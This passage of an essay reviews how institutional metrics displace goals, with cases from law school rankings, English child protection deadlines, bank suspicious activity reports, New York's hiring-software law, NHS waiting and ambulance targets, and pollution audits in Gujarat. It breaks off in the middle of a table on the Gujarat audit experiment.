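Nguyen illustrates the third step with an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The hide, an old English unit, was the amount of land needed to support a family, so a hide in a fertile valley was smaller than one in a desert. A king who gave each soldier a hide would have divided the land's usefulness more fairly than one who gave each soldier ten acres. But only people who knew the district could say how large a hide was, so a distant administration needed to measure land in acres.

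A better metric will therefore not remove the harm, because any metric that works across a large institution will fit individuals badly. Consent does not remove it either, because people can freely choose values that fit them badly. Nguyen leaves open whether losing control of one's values is also bad in itself. An earlier version of his argument relied on the claim that it is, but he abandoned that version after considering feminist work on how relationships shape people's autonomy.

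The argument is most persuasive about exercise, education or music, where people reasonably want different things, and less persuasive where almost everybody wants the same thing. A count of miners killed is standardised and leaves out a great deal, but a mine inspector who adopted it as a personal goal would lose little. Nguyen also needs more evidence for the first step. He supports it with his own experience and Millgram's theory, but doesn't compare the lives of people who tailored their values with those of people who did not.

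His best evidence of capture comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied American law schools after *US News & World Report* began to rank them. Before the rankings, schools pursued different missions, such as academic research, corporate practice or service to poor communities, and applicants had to think about what they wanted. The ranking depended most on the grades and test scores of incoming students and the employment of graduates. Schools that kept to a mission outside the formula fell in the ranking and then lost donations and applicants. Most eventually abandoned their missions.

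Nguyen distinguishes the schools from the applicants. Administrators could have kept their values and still had to chase the ranking, because their schools depended on it. Some applicants also had a practical reason to care, since employers look at rankings. But Espeland and Sauder reported that a majority of applicants seemed to care about rank for its own sake.

Another of his examples is the Human Development Index, the United Nations' ranking of countries by quality of life. Its creators published it with a long report in which they called it a gross oversimplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, governments largely ignored the report and became intensely interested in their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it. Nguyen concludes that the index captured whole cultures of government. But prestige is a reward, so ordinary incentives could also explain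 this case.

### Why clear numbers win arguments

Nguyen offers several reasons why people often come to believe in an institution's numbers rather than just use them in reports and funding requests. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to accept a claim when it is easy to process, even if it is easy only because it has been repeated or printed in a clearer typeface. Numbers are familiar and easy to process, so people may trust them more than the method behind them justifies.

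A standardised number is also easy to explain to strangers. An applicant who chose the highest-ranked law school can justify the decision in one sentence, while one who chose a school because its culture suits her has to describe herself and the school before anyone can judge the choice. The simpler explanation is not evidence of a better choice, because the ranking's makers have removed the details that would need explaining. Listeners can still find it more convincing, since they often take a clear explanation as a sign of good understanding, which is generally reasonable.

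Clear goals are also pleasant. Nguyen compares metrics with the scoring systems of games, in which players know exactly what they are trying to do and how well they have done. If everybody adopts the same score, they no longer have to explain their values or work out how to compare them. In his experience, even a group that agrees it cares more about fostering curiosity will base its daily decisions on whatever clear metrics are available.

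When a measure replaces the goal, people lose the ability to give weight to reasons that are hard to state. They also stop noticing what the metric leaves out, or dismiss it as unimportant. When Nguyen's book *The Score* came out in 2026, he told an interviewer how this had happened to him. As quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, he took up philosophy because he loved questions about the meaning of life, but in graduate school he learned to care about the ranking of journals and departments. He began writing papers that bored him to move up. Eventually he asked himself why he had given up better-paid careers for philosophy, a choice that only love of the work could justify, and then done work he didn't love.

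Nguyen realised something was wrong because he was bored. He thinks groups can also revise their values through experience if they have accessible signs of how well they are doing. An agency that measures only its own activity has no such sign, because its inspectors may enjoy their work and meet every target while the injury rate stays the same.

### Goal displacement and ceremonial structure

Sociologists studied the organisational version of this problem long before anyone named surrogation. In his 1940 essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*, Robert Merton observed that a bureaucracy needs its officials to follow rules reliably, so it trains and rewards them to do so. Officials then come to value the rules for their own sake and apply them even when that defeats the rules' purpose. Merton called this the displacement of goals. One of his examples was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian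 pilot on Admiral Byrd's American expedition to Antarctica. US officials refused him citizenship because the expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence in the United States.

Merton's explanation depends on the habits of officials. In 1977, John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained how an organisation could follow empty procedures even if its staff had no such habits. Organisations adopt the departments, plans and procedures that outsiders expect, because looking properly run brings legitimacy and resources. Often these structures do not suit the work, so the organisation keeps them for display and does the work in some other way. Meyer and Rowan described such structures as ceremonial. For example, a factory might set up a safety committee because its insurers expect one, and then ignore the committee's advice.

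The gap between an official policy and daily practice became known as decoupling. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that researchers who concentrated on this gap missed a more common and more consequential one. They call the first gap policy-practice decoupling, in which an organisation does not do what its policy requires, as when a factory ignores its safety committee. The second is means-ends decoupling, in which the organisation carries out the policy faithfully but the policy does little for the goal, as when the factory follows all the committee's advice and just as many workers get hurt.

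Growing pressure for accountability and transparency has made it harder for organisations to ignore their own policies, but it does much less to make those policies effective. Nestlé, for instance, made substantial efforts to set up a system to monitor and remedy child labour among its cocoa suppliers, including local training. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) reports that many years later these efforts had still not substantially reduced child labour on the farms. An auditor who checked only whether the system was in place would have missed this.

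### Wijen's trade-off

Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, argues that stricter enforcement can widen the gap between means and ends. He studies voluntary sustainability standards such as Fairtrade, which label products whose producers meet certain social or environmental rules. He calls a field opaque when observers struggle to see what firms do, identify causes and effects, and measure results. A shopper cannot tell from a banana, for example, how the grower treated the workers. Opacity makes it hard to get firms to comply, but Wijen argues that the usual remedies create new problems for achieving the goal.

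| What makes the field opaque | Why firms fail to comply | What improves compliance | How the remedy can harm the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many causes interact | Firms overlook important issues | Detailed, uniform rules | Firms attend to the listed items, and solving one problem can create another |
| Practices differ from place to place | Firms copy the wrong ones | Training in a single set of "best practices" | The practices fail where conditions are different |
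| Outsiders cannot see what firms do | Firms pretend to comply | Rewards for members, monitoring and sanctions | Firms lose the freedom to reach the goal in another way |

Fairtrade's ban on child labour is one of Wijen's examples. The rule is clear and an inspector can check it. But small farmers told critics of the scheme that enforcing it could reduce a family's income, and with it the children's chances of going to school. The critics also said that requiring farmers to join cooperatives had worsened exploitation by traditional cocoa bosses. These complaints show how a rule could defeat its own purpose, but not how often this happens. Wijen cites some studies that found sustainability standards had a positive effect, and others that found a modest effect, no effect or a negative relation.

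Loosening the rules also creates problems. If a standard lets each farm decide how to protect children, a farm that does nothing can claim to have its own approach, and the certifier will struggle to prove otherwise. So in an opaque field, a certifier has to choose between easily checked rules and discretion that firms can easily abuse. Wijen thinks certifiers can reduce this trade-off but not eliminate it. He suggests writing the key rules with the whole system in mind, encouraging firms to adopt the standard's goals as their own, and creating versions of the standard for particular settings.

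The trade-off between compliance and achievement exists because of opacity. If a certifier could cheaply find out how many children in each district were working and how many were in school, it could reward improvement and let farms choose their methods. Wijen's paper is theoretical and does not measure how much achievement is lost for a given amount of compliance.

### Why the arrangement lasts

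An organisation may keep a policy that does not work because it cannot learn from records of its own activity that the policy is failing.

A hypothetical chocolate company trains farmers to keep children out of dangerous work. Its records show training in 60 percent of its villages when a newspaper finds children using machetes. The obvious response is to train farmers in the other 40 percent. A few years later, the company has reached every village, and another newspaper finds the same thing. Managers conclude that one course was not enough and add a second, with an attendance register. Each decision is reasonable if training works but the company has done too little of it. The evidence would look the same if training had no effect. The company would have to compare child labour in trained and untrained villages to tell which is true, but it has no untrained villages left.

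Bromley and Powell argue that when organisations try to monitor and evaluate activities whose link to the goal is unclear, their internal structures become more complex, they reform themselves constantly, and they often divert resources from their core goals. The chocolate company, for example, would need staff to run the second course and check the registers. Those staff would produce more records of activity, which would make the programme look more thorough.

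Managers may also be too far from the results to notice the gap. Stål and Corvellec studied Swedish fashion retailers whose collection of used clothes did little for its stated purpose. According to a summary by Athanasopoulou and colleagues, the gap lasted because structural separation made it less visible to managers and separation in time made it seem legitimate. A manager who expects a programme's benefits to come later can accept poor results today without concluding that the programme has failed.

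### Coordination and accountability at scale

Large organisations have good reasons to use simple measures. No minister can visit every mine, and a legislature that cannot compare an agency's performance this year with last year's has little control over it. Defenders of metrics argue that if the critics had their way, officials would answer every question about performance with a story that nobody could check.

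Nguyen accepts much of this. He thinks a precise shared target is worthwhile despite its drawbacks for projects such as cutting carbon emissions or raising vaccination rates. He also describes, in slightly fictionalised form, how humanities staff at his university organised to defend their departments against budget cuts. They needed targets that the administration would understand and that a changing set of representatives could track for years. They chose a 5 percent increase in academic posts and a 20 percent increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen would have liked to add creative work, but nobody had a usable measure of creativity. He uses the term value swamping for cases like this, in which a group helps to set its own targets but large-scale coordination filters out whatever is hard to count. An agency that designs its own indicators faces the same pressure to leave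 out what it can't easily measure.

Nguyen's answer is "value federalism", in which people set some values on a large scale and others locally or individually, as federal countries do with laws. This is a good reply for fitness or music, but it is less useful to a mine safety agency, whose purpose is already national. Still, the objection does not justify judging that agency by its own activity. Coordination requires a number that many people can understand, and the number of miners killed or injured is as easy to understand as the number of inspections. Injury figures have faults too, but they would at least give managers a reason to ask whether inspections were working.

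Accountability poses a harder problem, because outsiders may find it difficult to check the methods that achieve results. Athanasopoulou and colleagues compared four large multinationals, which they called SouthMining, NorthMining, WaterCo and TobaCo. They conducted 81 interviews, mostly with managers, and collected 70 reports, newspaper articles and web pages. All four companies ranked the outside pressures on them in the same order, with regulation at the top, so the researchers looked inside the companies to explain their different results. They selected social and environmental projects that the companies had carried out and assessed whether managers and the intended beneficiaries thought the projects had worked. Means-ends decoupling was low at SouthMining and WaterCo and high at NorthMining and TobaCo.

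SouthMining and WaterCo experimented, using what they learned about each place to adapt what they did there. NorthMining and TobaCo used information from across the company to make their practices more uniform. SouthMining and WaterCo also involved more of their people in this work and were more confident that it was good for business, while the other two made a defensive business case for it.

This comparison supports Wijen's argument that effective methods have to vary with local conditions, but four companies are too few to establish it. A tobacco company may find it harder than a water company to satisfy the people it affects, whatever its methods, although comparing the two mining companies avoids this problem. Causation could also run the other way, if successful projects earn local managers more freedom to experiment. The researchers also judged success by what people thought of the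 projects and did not measure pollution or income themselves. They took beneficiaries' views from newspapers, campaign groups and other published sources. These views are a partial external anchor, since the companies did not control what all of these people said, but people who speak to newspapers may not be typical.

Athanasopoulou and colleagues review other studies with similar findings. Dick and Coule found that charities were more likely to achieve their aims when they could justify departing from accepted methods that did not work. A quantitative study by Olsen and colleagues found less means-ends decoupling among companies with better and more mature policies, and among those in voluntary international initiatives. So formal policies, as well as local freedom, can help.

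Athanasopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that experimentation is harder for outsiders to evaluate than consistency. An auditor with a standard checklist could easily confirm that NorthMining did the same thing at every site. At SouthMining, the auditor would find different practices at different sites, and would have to ask the people living near each mine whether they were better off.

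## Regulation: completion rates, report volumes and complaint counts

In the 2000s, English child protection services recorded in detail whether social workers followed procedure, but these records showed little about whether children were getting effective help.

### Assessment deadlines in child protection

When a teacher or police officer reports a concern about a child to an English local authority, a social worker may assess the family. By 2010, statutory guidance allowed 10 working days from the referral for an initial assessment and 35 for a more detailed "core" assessment. National indicators measured the share of assessments that social workers completed on time, and this completion rate served as a proxy for how promptly children in danger got help.

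Eileen Munro of the London School of Economics reviewed the system for the government, and *The Munro Review of Child Protection* (2011) recommended abolishing the deadlines because they "distort practice". Professionals told her that they too often felt they had to complete a form before a child could receive support, even when the need was obvious or urgent. Many authorities also treated the two assessments as separate jobs. A different social worker often carried out the core assessment and started again, so a family could have both assessments completed on time and still be waiting for help.

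Some children also need only a brief assessment before services begin, while others need a longer and broader one. Both kinds counted equally toward the completion rate if they were finished on time, and the rate did not measure whether the assessment was accurate or what happened to the child afterwards. Munro found that the profession had concentrated so much on assessing families on time that social workers learned too little in training about how to help them.

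The government had introduced the assessment framework in 2000 because professionals had become so absorbed in investigating alleged incidents of abuse that they paid too little attention to children's overall care. One of the framework's ten principles was that assessment is a continuing process, not a single event. Munro endorsed all ten, but found that the forms, software and performance targets that had developed around them were driving practice in the wrong direction.

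Changing the official criteria may not be enough to undo this. Ofsted, the inspectorate for children's services, had already published guidance that its inspectors would look at the quality of assessments, yet frontline staff still believed that process mattered most. Munro pointed out that people respond to how they think they are judged. Senior managers also tend to concentrate on whatever is easy to measure, because it is easier to control.

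Her evidence came mainly from people who worked in the system, and included about 550 survey responses, visits to local authorities and meetings with 250 children and young people. Munro had also cited research by Karen Broadhurst and colleagues, who found that timescales and performance management appeared to dominate the work. This is good evidence of how the deadlines changed what social workers did, but it does not show how many children came to harm as a result, because nobody compared children's safety in authorities with high and low completion rates.

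Munro still wanted help to be timely. She recommended removing the distinction between initial and core assessments, along with their deadlines, and asking each authority to attend to how quickly it identified needs and provided help, how good its assessments were, and whether the help worked. Timeliness would then apply to the child's whole path through the system, not only its first stage. Eight local authorities tested more flexible assessments between March and September 2011, according to the Department for Education's *Munro Review of Child Protection*. In its *Government response*, the UK Government accepted the recommendation and promised to remove the timescales from its guidance. In 2013, new guidance reintroduced a deadline, though a looser one of 45 working days for a single combined assessment.

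Munro thought the best indicator would be the local rate of abuse and neglect, but this is difficult to measure accurately. Other figures can be read in opposite ways. If an authority removes few children from their families, its social workers may be skilled at making homes safe, or they may be missing serious danger. She therefore wanted inspectors to treat figures as a reason to ask questions, and to observe social workers and talk to children directly.

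### Suspicious activity reports

An authority that missed a child protection deadline lost some standing with its inspectors. A bank that fails to report money laundering can face a large fine, so it has a strong reason to increase the number of reports it files, which is also an internal signal.

American banks must send a suspicious activity report to the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) when they suspect that a transaction involves crime. FinCEN received about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal year 2023. The reports are supposed to help investigators find criminals, but a regulator can count them far more easily than it can measure the laundering they prevent. Judge and Kashyap (2024) describe the American regime as expansive and expensive, and note that it has received remarkably little public or academic debate.

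In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), the economist Előd Takáts models how such a system can produce too many reports. A bank monitors its customers' transactions and passes suspicious ones to the government, which uses the reports to choose whom to investigate. The bank is never certain which transactions are criminal. It pays a fine if it fails to report one that turns out to be laundering, but pays only for the paperwork if it reports an innocent one. A moderate fine makes the bank report its strongest suspicions. If the fine is too high, the bank also reports transactions it barely suspects, and investigators learn less from the reports.

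A simple model shows how fast this can happen. Let p be the chance that a transaction is laundering, F the fine the bank expects if it fails to report a laundering transaction, and c the cost of a report. The bank saves money by reporting whenever p × F is greater than c, so it reports everything with p above c/F. Suppose a report costs $100 and the bank has 111,100 transactions: 100 with a 50 percent chance of laundering, 1,000 with a 5 percent chance, 10,000 with a 0.5 percent chance, and 100,000 with a 0.05 percent chance. Each group contains 50 laundering cases on average. Investigators can look into 100 reports and have to choose them at random.

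| Expected fine for a missed case | Bank reports if the chance of laundering is above | Reports filed | Laundering cases reported | Cases investigators find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| $10,000 | 1% | 1,100 | 100 | 9 |
| $100,000 | 0.1% | 11,100 | 150 | 1.4 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.01% | 111,100 | 200 | 0.2 |

As the fine rises, the reports cover a growing share of the laundering, from a quarter of the cases to all of them, but investigators find fewer cases. In the last row the bank reports every transaction, which gives investigators no more information than reporting none. Abolishing the fine would not help either, because this bank files no reports when the fine is below $200. Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report, which would discourage the bank from filing weak ones.

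The result in this example depends largely on investigators choosing reports at random. If banks honestly stated in each report how suspicious they were, investigators could start with the 100 strongest reports and find 50 cases whatever the fine. A weak report can also become useful when software links it to others about the same person. So whether more reports dilute the information depends partly on what the reports contain and how investigators search them.

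The available figures on use can both be right, because one is a share of reports and the other is a share of investigators. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large American banks, a median of 4 percent of reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. GAO surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies and found that more than 72 percent of their personnel had used reports filed under the same law in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Most investigators could find the database useful even if most of the reports in it attract no attention. The 4 percent figure also probably understates use, since investigators can search the database without telling the bank. Banks bear the cost of filing, which gives their trade group an interest in a low figure.

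Takáts found evidence consistent with his model, but a later study from Italy points the other way. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, used confidential data on inspections and on the number and quality of each bank's reports to compare banks before and after an inspection with banks that had not had one. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This result is compatible with the model, which predicts dilution only when the pressure is excessive, but it shows that a rise in reporting under pressure is not in itself a sign of crying wolf. To tell whether it is, a regulator has to assess the quality of the additional reports.

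Reformers have mostly tried to change what banks look for. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) describes how both the United States and Europe have moved from fixed reporting rules towards a risk-based approach, in which banks concentrate on the customers and transactions that seem most dangerous. In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal banking regulators also told banks that they need not document a decision not to file a report. In the model, this makes not filing less work, so a bank should file somewhat fewer weak reports. But the penalty for missing a real case still far exceeds the burden of filing an unnecessary report, and that difference drives over-reporting in the model.

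### Complaints about hiring software in New York

Banks produce too many reports because failing to report is risky for them. Job applicants in New York report too little, since they often do not know there is anything to report.

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs and promotions. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers must have this software independently audited for bias every year, post the audit publicly and notify candidates about the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can seek civil penalties. It relied largely on complaints to find violations, but it received very few complaints.

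In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. His auditors checked 32 companies that the department had also reviewed. The department had found one case of non-compliance and the auditors found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). A sample of 32 companies is too small to show how common violations are across the city, but because both reviews covered the same companies, the gap shows that the department missed problems that another reviewer could see.

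The audit called enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's own reviews. These faults are separate, since better handling of complaints would not have helped the department recognise the 16 further problems in companies it had already examined.

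An applicant has to take several steps before a violation becomes a complaint. As a hypothetical example, suppose that employers who break the law screen 4,000 people. If one in 20 finds out that software was involved, one in ten of those knows that the city regulates it, and one in five of those decides to complain, four people will call the city's 311 hotline. The auditors tested that hotline, and 75 percent of the test calls went wrong, according to a guide for employers by N'dure. At that rate, the department would record one complaint. Steps like these can turn thousands of affected applicants into a handful of complaints.

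The law's notice requirement makes the count even less reliable. Candidates who are told about an employer's software can complain if its audit is out of date, but candidates who are never told do not know there is anything to complain about. The most serious violations may therefore produce the fewest complaints. The comptroller's newsletter, reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), reports that the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, which often left applicants unaware that software was screening them.

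A rising count would be just as hard to interpret. If the city advertised the law and repaired its hotline, complaints could increase tenfold even as compliance improved. The audit made 13 recommendations that would move the department towards looking for violations itself, and the department promised improvements. Checking a random sample of employers every year would give it a much better estimate of compliance than complaints can, provided its reviewers learned to recognise a violation.

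### Sparrow's case for organising around harms

The three agencies' figures all describe their procedures. Malcolm Sparrow, a former British detective who teaches at Harvard's Kennedy School, thinks this follows from how regulators organise themselves. In *The Regulatory Craft* (2000), he observes that most agencies divide their work by function, such as inspection or investigation, or by process, such as handling complaints or reviewing reports. Each unit then measures how much of its workload it completes and how quickly. Harms do not follow these divisions. For example, children falling from the windows of rented flats might concern housing inspectors, doctors and landlords, but no agency has a process for dealing with such falls.

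Sparrow proposes that regulators pick out specific, important problems and organise projects around them. A team nominates a problem, defines it precisely, and decides how to measure success. It then devises a response, carries it out while monitoring the results, and closes the project. Because the team chooses its measure before its method, it cannot easily use the method as the measure. A team that set out to reduce falls from windows would count falls, and might discover that window guards work better than inspections.

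One of Sparrow's examples is OSHA's office in Maine, which in the early 1990s stood out for the citations and fines it issued, while the state's workplace injury rate was among the worst in the country. The office then identified the 200 employers with the most injury claims and let them choose between finding and fixing their own hazards and facing a thorough inspection. By OSHA's account, nearly six in ten participating employers reduced their injury rates, and together they identified many times more hazards than its inspectors could have cited.

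This result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The 200 employers had the most claims, so some had probably been through an unlucky period and would have improved anyway. A comparison with similar employers outside the programme would have shown how much of the improvement the programme caused.

In *The Character of Harms* (2008), Sparrow considers harms that mostly go unreported, such as fraud, corruption and some kinds of sexual violence. The number of known cases is the number of actual cases multiplied by the share that come to light. If known fraud doubles, there may be twice as much fraud, or the agency may have become twice as good at finding it. He therefore recommends measuring the extent of such problems separately, for example by thoroughly checking a random sample of claims. This directly addresses the problem with New York's complaint count but helps less with money laundering,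 because investigators who examined a random sample of transactions might still be unable to tell which were criminal.

Organising around harms also has drawbacks. An agency still has to process complaints and meet its statutory duties, and projects take time away from that work. It also has to decide which harms to leave alone, which is difficult to defend when one of them kills somebody. And if the agency chooses both the problem and the measure, it can choose problems that are already going away. Sparrow's method makes the agency more likely to measure an outcome, but somebody outside the agency still needs to check its choices and its figures.

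### A waiting-time target that shortened waits

Numerical targets can also do what their designers intended. In the early 1990s, some patients in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) waited more than two years for planned operations. In 2000 the government announced that it would cut the maximum wait in England in stages, from 18 months to six by the end of 2005. Under a regime that critics called "targets and terror", it published each hospital's performance, gave successful managers more freedom and threatened unsuccessful ones with dismissal.

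Scotland had a similar health service but did not adopt the English regime. Its government kept a 12-month guarantee but did not publish waits for individual hospitals or attach strong penalties. In *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) therefore subtracted the change in Scottish waits between 1997/98 and 2003/04 from the change in English waits. Assuming that both countries would otherwise have followed the same trend, they attributed the difference to the policy. They estimated that the regime reduced the number of people waiting more than six months by about 20 percent and the number waiting a year or more by nearly 60 percent.

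The published figures for the two countries were not fully comparable. Scotland, for instance, had a list of deferred patients with no guaranteed waiting time. Propper and colleagues therefore also used unpublished data. English waits fell relative to Scottish ones in all three sources they examined, though the size of the effect varied. They tried to account for spending, which may have risen faster in England. Their data did not allow them to look for side effects. The study compares strictly enforced targets with weakly enforced ones, so it does not show what targets achieve by themselves.

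Enforcement seems to matter. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared England with Wales, which after 2001 differed mainly in what happened to hospitals that failed. Judith Hibbard and colleagues found further support in a controlled experiment in Wisconsin, where they ranked 24 hospitals on the quality of their care. Some hospitals had their results published, some received them privately and some received no report. Those with published results made significantly greater efforts to improve. Publication did not cause them to lose or gain patients, but managers of the poorly rated hospitals said they were worried about their reputations.

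### The eight-minute ambulance target

English ambulance services came under the same regime. They had to reach 75 percent of "category A" calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. In 2000–01, three of 32 services met this target. By 2004–05, 26 of 31 did.

If ambulance crews take varying times to reach patients and staff record those times accurately, the number of responses should fall fairly smoothly from one minute to the next. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes services where the number jumped just before the eight-minute target and then dropped sharply. Government inspectors concluded that staff in about a third of services had "corrected" times so that slightly longer responses appeared to meet the target.

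The inspectors also tested the pattern statistically, using responses recorded between 7:01 and 8:00 to predict how many there should be between 8:01 and 9:00. In most of the services with a marked break, the actual number fell outside the predicted range. One service had a spike at every full minute, but only because its staff were entering many response times by hand and rounding them.

But the corrections account for only part of the improvement. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that the most dramatic corrections would have raised a service's performance by at most 6 percent, while performance had improved by up to 20 percent since 1999. In Wales and Scotland, which had the same target without the same threat to reputations, services were still reaching fewer than 60 percent of category A calls in time. No target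 required English services to reach 75 percent of their less urgent calls within eight minutes, and only one ever did.

Bevan and Hamblin worry more about the definition of a category A call. Each service decided for itself which calls might be life-threatening, and the share ranged from under 10 to over 50 percent. Services also started the clock at different moments. A service could improve its score by moving calls between categories or starting the clock later, and neither would leave a spike at eight minutes. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues reclassified calls to meet the target, but the inspectors found hard evidence of it only once.

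### What separates the two targets

Hospitals, like ambulance services, manipulated their figures. National auditors found that nine NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. One major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Bevan and Hood stress that nobody systematically audited the figures, so the extent of manipulation is unknown.

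Propper and colleagues tested whether waits fell, whereas the ambulance inspectors tested whether staff had altered records. A target can shorten waits and also lead staff to alter records, and the ambulance target apparently did both.

Even so, the waiting-time target was harder to meet just by changing the records than the ambulance target was. To make a 14-month wait appear to meet a 12-month limit, a hospital has to remove two months from the record of a patient who knows how long the wait was, whereas an ambulance control room needs to remove only a few seconds from a time that the patient is in no condition to check. Many ambulance responses fall just outside the limit, so small changes can turn many failures into successes. The control room also judged how urgent each call was and recorded when the clock started and stopped, so it controlled almost everything that went into its score.

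The targets also differ in whether what they measure matters in itself. A long wait for an operation is a harm, because the patient spends it in pain or unable to work. If waits really become shorter, most patients benefit, even if the target leaves out other parts of their care. An ambulance's arrival time matters mainly because it affects whether the patient lives. One Scottish study estimated that survival after a cardiac arrest outside hospital would rise from 6 percent to 8 percent if ambulances arrived within eight minutes, and to 10 percent if they arrived within five. Arriving slightly after eight minutes is therefore nearly as good as arriving slightly before, but staff commonly felt that a patient saved at 8.01 minutes counted as a failure under the target.

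Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010), in *Incentives and targets in hospital care*, suggest another condition, that targets may work where people broadly agree that performance has to improve. This fits hospital waits, which voters, patients and politicians had complained about for years. But it does not distinguish them from ambulance response times, since people also agreed that ambulances should respond quickly to heart attacks.

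Strong penalties produced both the improvement and the manipulation. Bevan and Hamblin accept this and argue that if nobody has a reason to game a system, nobody takes it seriously. They recommend keeping strong penalties and building in checks on gaming from the start. For ambulances, they suggest also recording how often crews restart a patient's heart after a cardiac arrest. If response times improved but this figure did not, somebody would have to explain why. The government could have added such checks but did not. Inspectors identified Wiltshire's ambulance service as among the worst offenders, but up to three years later its control room staff were still changing response times. They did so for nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

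A third NHS target shows how much an outcome measure can add. From 2004, English emergency departments had to admit patients, or treat and discharge them, within four hours. The King's Fund (2010), a health think tank, cites an analysis in which 66 percent of patients admitted to a ward left the emergency department in the ten minutes before the deadline, compared with 21 percent of all patients. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 percent of patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 percent of patients surveyed said they had.

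A paper quoted in Club Troppo's *When big brother knows best* (2018) estimated that the four-hour target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14 percent. The target also distorted medical decisions, since doctors treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them to expensive hospital beds. By comparing patients of different severity and hospitals with different levels of crowding, the paper found strong signs that the shorter waits, not the extra admissions, had saved lives. The rush before the deadline showed that staff were responding to the target, but data on deaths were needed to tell whether patients were better off.

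These gains were temporary. The NHS last met most of its main waiting-time targets in 2015, according to *A decade of failure to uphold NHS patients’ rights to timely care* by the Nuffield Trust, a health policy research organisation. The trust argues that focusing on targets without the money and capacity to meet them has distracted the government from measures that could shorten waits, such as building up services outside hospitals.

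## Auditing: records of compliance and the conditions they certify

Nobody systematically audited the waiting times that English hospitals reported, and regular audits would probably have caught some of the false ones. But auditors mostly work from an organisation's own records, and a factory with complete paperwork can still pollute a river. How much an audit adds depends on what the auditors measure themselves and on who chooses and pays them.

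### Auditing the control system

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, wrote *The Audit Society* (1997) to explain why so many kinds of audit had appeared in Britain and North America since the early 1980s. Besides company accounts, auditors now examined hospitals, teaching, technology, environmental performance and value for money. Power traced this growth to political demands for accountability and control, and argued that people expected more of audits than auditors could deliver.

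In a small shop, auditors might check every transaction. A large company has too many, so they examine its internal controls, such as a rule that a second person approves each payment, and test a sample of transactions to see whether staff follow the controls. This works tolerably well for financial accounts, because auditors can also compare the books with bank statements and count the stock. Auditors judging whether a university teaches well have no equivalent of a bank statement. They can establish that the university has a quality policy, that its committees meet and that somebody reads the student questionnaires.

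The university then has a reason to produce more policies, minutes and questionnaires. Power thought that organisations reshape themselves in this way to become auditable, and that this goes wrong in two ways. Some organisations create a separate office to satisfy the auditors and leave the work unchanged. In others, staff change the work itself to suit the auditors' priorities, as when researchers choose projects they can publish before the next assessment. An audit would not detect means-ends decoupling in either case, because an auditor who confirms that staff followed a policy has not checked whether the policy works.

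*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) answers three criticisms of *The Audit Society*: that it concentrated on the United Kingdom, that it selected cases in which auditing had gone wrong, and that it lacked a mechanism to explain why the effects persist. The second criticism is the most damaging, because someone who studies only organisations that auditing has distorted cannot tell how often this happens or whether other organisations benefited. Power had already proposed a mechanism in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), which is about how organisations build and maintain audit trails. On that account, auditing can add value and is not inherently harmful. To find out when it adds value, researchers have to compare auditors' reports with independent measurements of the same conditions.

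### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Researchers made that comparison in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996, the state's High Court began requiring plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant hired and paid its auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants and recommended improvements. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to requalify every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

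Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audit system unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper one would have cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the pollution readings.

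Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half of the plants at random and changed how auditing worked for them.

| | Usual audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays, and how much | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
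| Who rechecks the readings | Nobody, as a rule | Engineering colleges, which repeat a random 20 percent without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter |

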